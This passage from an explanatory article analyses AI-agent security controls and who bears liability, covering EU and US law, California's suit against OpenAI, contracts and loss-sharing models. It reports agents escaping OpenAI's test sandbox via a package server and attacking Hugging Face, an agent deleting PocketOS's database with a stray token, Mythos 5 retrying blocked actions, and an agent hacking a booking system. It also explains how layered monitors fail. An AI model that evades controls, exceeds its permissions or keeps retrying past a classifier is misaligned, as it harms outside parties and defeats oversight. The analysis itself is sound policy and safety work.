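OpenAI's approach is to use several independent controls, so that an agent has to defeat all of them. If three controls each fail in one case out of ten, and the failures are independent, all three fail in one case out of a thousand. This figure depends heavily on the failures being independent. If a single flaw disables all three controls in one case out of a hundred, and they otherwise fail independently, the chance that nothing stops the agent rises from 0.1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent.

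Anthropic's experiment with the testers helps show how independent human approval and auto mode are as controls. People rejected 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that auto mode blocked (about 15 per cent), but only six of the 116 that its classifier missed (about 5 per cent). The missed commands were apparently harder for people to recognise too, so adding human approval would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

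OpenAI's package server was a more serious shared weakness, because the agents used it both to exchange messages and to reach the internet. The agents also didn't have to defeat every control at once. They gained administrator access to the server on 26 June, kept it until 5 July, and used it to get further. Layers add much less protection if nobody notices and repairs a failed one while the others still work.

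OpenAI has since removed the package server from these tests and placed separate network controls around the sandbox and around the computers that run it. It is also using its own models to search for gaps. A control run by another organisation is likely to be even more independent. For example, a flaw in the company's harness doesn't change the payee list at the bank, although an agent that steals a director's login might be able to change both the harness and the list.

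### What is left for the weights

Some jobs need broad permissions. An agent that maintains a company's servers must be able to delete things, and nobody can list in advance every action that "sort things out with the printing firm" might require. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user let what the agent read determine which action it took. *Kairos* (2026), another system that enforces security outside the model, shows how hard it is to control such work this way. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, it barely reduced what the agent could do when there was no attack. Under attack, the agent completed 37.1 per cent of the user's tasks with the system, compared with 55.5 per cent without it.

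When permissions are broad, the model has to choose well among the actions they allow, and developers can train it to do so. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes training an agent to prefer the least powerful tool, to try again after a temporary failure, and to use a more powerful tool only as a last resort. This training would have been relevant to PocketOS, where the agent ran into a credentials problem and used a token that could delete the database.

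The weights also affect how well the outside limits work. Anthropic continued some of its replays from the point where auto mode blocked an action. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried a variation of the same action and got blocked again. A classifier that misses one action in ten will probably stop an agent that gives up after the first block, but an agent that keeps trying has many more chances to get through.

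Li and Zhao want limits enforced outside the model, and they see this as a reason to remove the model's own defences. That would make sense if the outside check caught every dangerous action, but in Anthropic's experiment auto mode missed 11 per cent of them. At that rate, a model that proposes ten times as many dangerous actions will get about ten times as many past the check.

The spending cap has the same limitation. Suppose the company raises the cap from €500 to €50,000 so that the agent can pay for an office renovation. If one payment in 10,000 is wrong, the average loss per payment rises from €0.05 to as much as €5. If the company can't lower the cap again, it can reduce this loss only by catching or recovering more of the wrong payments, or by using a model that makes fewer of them.

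## Who is responsible for what an agent does

Some wrong payments will get past the model, the checks and the bank, and somebody has to bear the loss. If the office agent sends €1,840 to account C, the thief owes the money, but the company will rarely find the thief. The company then bears the loss unless it can recover the money from somebody else, such as the model's developer, the maker of the harness or the bank. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* points out that in most countries an AI agent isn't a legal person. The company therefore can't sue the agent there, because the agent can't own property or owe damages.

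Arguments about who should bear the losses an agent causes usually start from one of two principles. The principle of control is that people should answer for what was theirs to decide. The principle of cheapest prevention is that the loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost.

### Control and cheapest prevention

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea of cheapest prevention in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), and the economist Steven Shavell later worked out mathematically how liability rules change the care people take. The aim in Shavell's models is to make the total cost of accidents and precautions as small as possible. For an agent, that total is roughly

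x + y + p(x, y) · L

where x is what the developer spends on prevention, y is what the deployer spends, p is the chance of a loss given both amounts, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose wrong payments cost each company that runs the office agent €1,000 a year. A company can prevent 90 per cent of that loss with a payee list, which takes €100 of staff time a year to maintain. The developer can halve the loss for all its customers with extra training that costs €2 million a year. With 10,000 customers, the training costs €200 per company. A company that already has a payee list would save only another €50, so the training isn't worth paying for. If every company has a list, the training becomes worthwhile above 40,000 customers, and with a million customers it costs only €2 per company.

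The developer sets the weights and each company sets its agent's permissions, however many customers the developer has. But the case for making the developer act gets stronger as more companies use its model.

The two principles often assign responsibility to the same party. Replit, for example, had set up one database for both testing and live use, and it began separating the two within days of the deletion, so it controlled the setup and could fix it fairly easily.

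For PocketOS, asking who controlled the agent and asking who could have prevented the deletion most cheaply give different answers. Anthropic, Cursor and PocketOS each controlled part of what the agent did, through the model, the harness and the stray token respectively. Railway controlled only what happened when a deletion request arrived. But Railway already had a 48-hour delay for deletions on its website, and extending it to the API would probably have been cheaper than anything the others could have done.

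If responsibility falls on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply, it can fall on the victim. OpenAI's agents found working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, and finding and cancelling them beforehand might have cost Hugging Face very little. Many people would still think it unfair to make Hugging Face pay for an attack by someone else's agents.

A user may have little control over an agent's methods. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that an Australian asked an agent to get a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else to make room. The user chose the goal but had no obvious reason to expect the agent to hack the system.

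The control principle also depends on which kind of control counts. A developer chooses how to train a model but can't predict everything the model will do. If developers were responsible only for behavior they predicted, they could avoid responsibility by testing less. The cheapest-prevention principle avoids this problem because testing is a precaution, and one developer can usually test a model for less than thousands of customers would spend testing it separately.

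### European rules

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market, while a deployer uses a system in its work. Most of the duties apply before anything goes wrong, and the Act doesn't give victims a right to damages. The Act's first substantive amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review.

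| Role | Main duties | Start date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, follow copyright rules, publish a summary of the training data | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Also test the model against attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | The same |
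| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, build in logging and human oversight, protect the system against manipulation | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep logs and report serious incidents | The same as for providers of high-risk systems |

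The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that every frontier model probably exceeds. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amendment also gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

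The Act's list of high-risk uses includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Paying invoices isn't on the list, so the company with the office agent will have few duties under the Act even after December 2027. If the same agent ranked job applicants, the company would need a competent person to oversee it. The Act's rules depend mainly on what a system is for and much less on its permissions, so an agent with a login to a €2,000,000 account can face lighter rules than one that only ranks CVs.

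Under the Act, a deployer takes on the provider's heavier duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or adapts an ordinary one to a high-risk purpose. Srinivasan (2026) notes that the split between providers and deployers leaves gaps when an agent behaves in ways its designers didn't anticipate. Laboratory incidents may fall into another gap, because the Act excludes most research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Its duties therefore probably did not cover OpenAI's unreleased research model.

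The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation for harm caused by defective products. Member countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. Manufacturers have to pay even if they took reasonable care, a rule known as strict liability. The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, and treats software built into another product as a component. If a defective model makes an agent defective, an injured person can claim the full amount from either the agent's manufacturer or the model's.

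Several of the directive's rules reflect the control a manufacturer keeps over a product after selling it. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by arguing that a defect appeared after the sale if an update under its control caused it. It owes the victim no less if an attacker contributed to the harm, and it can't exclude its liability to the victim by contract. A court can presume that a product was defective if the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that one is likely.

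Yet these rules would have helped almost none of the victims in the incidents above. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they don't use professionally. The company's €1,840, PocketOS's booking records and Hugging Face's private code fall outside those limits. The developer who lost a personal website to Opus 5 comes closest to qualifying, but the new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Most businesses will have to rely on their contracts and on national negligence law, under which a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care.

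### American rules

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't specify which of these defendants should pay. Each can still deny that it caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and can argue that somebody else was at fault. If PocketOS sued Cursor in California, Cursor couldn't argue in its defence that the agent had acted alone, but it could still point to the token that PocketOS left in a file, or to Railway's immediate deletion.

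Liability is less certain under federal law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, summarises a Bloomberg report in which legal experts doubt that existing law is enough. The main US hacking law applies only to intentional acts, and nobody may have intended what an autonomous agent does. The courts also haven't settled whether a model's developer or its business customer should be liable for the agent's actions. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, pointed out that an agent could do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that nobody might be liable under current law.

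The Trump administration nevertheless prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they didn't reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care.

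Scholars disagree about how much liability law needs to change. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI largely fits traditional legal principles. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Herbosch thinks the distinctive problems arise only with complex systems and systems that benefit third parties, and recommends targeted changes.

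### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general statutes, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisance. California also has a law on frontier AI, SB 53, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents. But under the law's main provision on loss of control, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

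The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure sandboxes with robust monitoring, while failing to follow its own policies, including its Preparedness Framework. Under this law, the state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone, only that its statements were likely to mislead the public.

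Kendrick defines a public nuisance as "an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public" in *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance*. Governments have used the doctrine against tobacco, opioid and oil companies. Young (2026) notes that at least two public-nuisance suits against social-media companies have survived motions to dismiss. But in 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson, partly because a manufacturer generally doesn't control its product after selling it. That reasoning would help OpenAI less, because its agents were running on its own servers.

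OpenAI could instead argue that a break-in at a private company doesn't interfere with a public right. The state may respond by pointing to the number of incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other alleged targets, including the RubyGems software repository, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. The state also alleges that some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

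A private person who brings a nuisance claim also has to show a right to sue. A Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company had safety measures. The resident failed to show that right in September 2025, but the judge allowed an amended nuisance claim, according to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Bonta doesn't face this obstacle, because California law lets authorised public officials sue to end a public nuisance.

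The complaint's central allegation is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI's published timeline partly supports this. The company resumed its hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over its package server, which is good evidence that it should have expected another escape. The timeline doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have expected an attack on an outside company. Whether it acted "knowingly", as the complaint alleges, is even harder to judge, because the company says its incident-response leaders hadn't been told about the message board.

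Courts have recently been willing to look at how companies design their products. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* describes jury verdicts against Meta in New Mexico and California based on design choices that made harm foreseeable, not on what other people had posted. California's case against OpenAI similarly concerns how the company set up its tests.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI withheld details about the full set of incidents it knew of.

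California wants an injunction to change OpenAI's practices, an order to end the alleged nuisance, the surrender of profits from the practices at issue, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The total penalty would depend mainly on how the court counted violations. If the court counted eighty incidents once against each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. A million misled customers, counted the same way, would bring the total to $5 billion. The injunction could matter more than the penalties, because it could govern how OpenAI tests unreleased models.

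OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general's office.

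Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google show that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI. But a common practice can still be careless, and a danger that every lab recognises is easier to foresee. The comparison therefore helps OpenAI more against the claim that its precautions were unusually poor than against the claim that it was careless. It doesn't rebut the claim that the company misled the public.

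The court hasn't ruled on any of the claims. OpenAI can ask the judge to dismiss the case before the two sides exchange evidence, and the state would have to prove its allegations at trial if they don't settle.

### What the contracts say

A business that loses money through an agent usually has to check its contract first to see who is responsible. In 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms made customers responsible for deciding whether the model's outputs suited their purpose and when a person should review them. The terms generally limited each side's liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's terms for individuals limited its liability to the amount the user had paid over 12 months or $100, whichever was greater. Both companies offered their services "as is", without promising that they would work correctly.

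Suppose the company pays $200 a month for a hosted model and its agent destroys data worth $200,000. If the developer's liability is limited to 12 months of fees, the company can recover at most $2,400, even if a court decides that faulty training caused the whole loss. Apart from protecting its reputation and sales, the developer has little financial reason to prevent the other $197,600 of damage.

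Critics object that such arrangements separate responsibility from control. The company can't inspect or change the weights, but it bears most of the loss if the weights lead to a bad action. Research ICT Africa's *Determining responsibility for agentic AI* warns that users may suffer the social harms of agents while developers avoid technical accountability and legal liability. The policy brief recommends holding developers responsible for the technology they profit from.

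The criticism is strongest where the customer could not have prevented the harm, as with EchoLeak, which customers using Microsoft's Copilot couldn't fix themselves. It is weaker where the customer chose a login with broad access, because no developer could price that risk without knowing what the login allowed. Large customers can also negotiate better terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to defend paying business customers against certain copyright claims over their models' outputs, so developers can accept liability when customers care enough about a risk.

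These limits bind only the people who agreed to them. If the office agent emails a customer's bank details to a stranger, the customer can sue without regard to the limits because the customer has no contract with the model's developer. The office company may then owe the customer far more than it can recover from the developer. A National Law Review article on lawsuits against OpenAI advises companies throughout the AI supply chain to revisit their contract clauses on who reimburses whom.

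### Most of the responsibility on the developer

Scale is the main reason to hold the developer responsible. One change to the weights can protect every customer, and a developer with a million customers can spread the cost so that each pays very little. The developer also knows the most about how the model behaves, and it can include the expected cost of harm in its price.

A developer that doesn't pay for the harm its models cause may give safety too little weight. If Anthropic had expected to pay for Mythos 5's bad actions, it might have tested more carefully before leaving the impossible tasks out of the model's training.

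Strict liability would strengthen this incentive. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the harm that remains. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk of agents harming third parties. One reason to doubt it, based on Shavell's work, is that a careful company that doesn't pay for the remaining harm has no incentive to do less of a risky activity, such as running hacking tests, even when the harm outweighs the benefit.

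Some existing law supports this view. The European think tank interface cites the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from a vehicle's occupant to its manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle is sufficiently autonomous. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. Because Google controlled both the model and the product, the ruling is a weaker guide to cases where a model runs in another company's harness.

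Under this allocation, the developer would refund the €1,840 sent to account C, and Anthropic would pay for PocketOS's losses. Neither customer would then have much reason to take precautions. The company might not set up a payee list, even though the list prevents more of its loss than the extra training does. Developers could try to exclude customers who give agents broad permissions, but Anthropic could not see PocketOS's forgotten token.

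This rule fits the Hugging Face break-in much better. OpenAI had trained the models, chosen the tests and run the servers, so making the company pay wouldn't weaken any customer's incentives. Hugging Face also had no way to choose a safer model or negotiate a better contract.

### Most of the responsibility on the deployer

The deployer knows things that the developer doesn't. The office company knows how much money is in its account, whether a director must approve payments and what the employee is allowed to ask for. It can also lower the possible loss without changing the model, for example with the €500 transfer cap.

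The deployer decides to use an agent because it expects to benefit. An employer generally has to pay for the mistakes its employees make at work, even though somebody else educated them, and that rule extends naturally to agents. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds. If deployers were liable, injured outsiders would also know whom to sue without having to find out who trained the model. Research ICT Africa's *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* recommends making service providers liable because they are often in the best position to compensate people.

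This allocation gives a reasonable result for the payment to account C. The company could have kept a payee list for €100 a year, but it chose to let the agent pay accounts that nobody had confirmed.

PocketOS's responsibility is harder to judge. It deployed the agent and kept the token, but its founder says it didn't know the token could delete a database. It also couldn't tell how often Claude would guess instead of asking. A small business will often know less about an agent's risks than its suppliers do, so making it bear the whole loss would punish it for not knowing facts that only the suppliers could easily discover. It could buy insurance, but an insurer would need the same facts to set a fair price.

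OpenAI would be responsible for the Hugging Face break-in under this rule too, because it put the agents to work. The result would differ for AISI, which ran hacking tests on models that other organisations had trained. AISI would be responsible for what Mythos 5 did to an open-source project, although five other models in the same set-up did nothing similar. Anthropic would not be liable for the difference its training made.

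### Shared responsibility

The developer and the deployer can often each take precautions that the other can't, so both need a reason to act. Splitting every loss equally doesn't guarantee that they have one. In the payee-list example, the extra training prevents €50 of loss per customer. If the developer pays only half of any loss, it saves €25 per customer and needs 80,000 customers to recover the cost of the training, even though the total savings cover that cost at 40,000.

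One solution in Shavell's models makes liability depend on whether each party took reasonable precautions. If the company keeps a payee list and the developer skips worthwhile training, the developer pays for the whole remaining loss. If the developer does the training but the company keeps no list, the company pays. If both take the precautions that are worth their cost, the victim bears the loss.

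Courts could fairly easily decide whether a company should have kept a payee list, but would find it much harder to decide how well a developer should have trained its model. Coding attacks on Opus 5 almost never worked in the tests Anthropic reported in July, but they usually worked in September's tests, which used a stronger attacker. A court could therefore find the same model's training adequate or inadequate, depending on which test it accepted.

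In the account C case, the company would probably bear most of the loss if it had no payee list. The developer might owe a share if the email contained a common attack that comparable models resist. The harness maker might also owe a share if a summary omitted that the account number came from an email.

Suppose a court put the PocketOS loss at $100,000 and assigned 40 per cent of the fault to PocketOS, 30 per cent to Railway and 15 per cent each to Cursor and Anthropic. PocketOS would bear $40,000, and the other three would owe it $60,000 in total unless their contracts reduced that amount. The percentages are only illustrative, but sharing the loss would give Railway a reason to add its delay and PocketOS a reason to protect its tokens.

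Sharing responsibility would change much less in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was both developer and deployer. The maker of the package server might bear some responsibility for the flaws in its software, although nobody outside OpenAI's test environment could have stopped the agents from exploiting them there. Sharing is better suited to the tests that Irregular set up for several developers, because Irregular's mistake gave the agents internet access and the developers had trained the models that then attacked real companies.

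To divide a loss, a court has to reconstruct what happened, which interface calls the "many hands" problem. For PocketOS, the court would need the context the model received, Cursor's instructions and Railway's record of the deletion, and different companies would hold this evidence. Srinivasan argues that policymakers should require systems for tracing agents' actions before serious harm forces courts to improvise.
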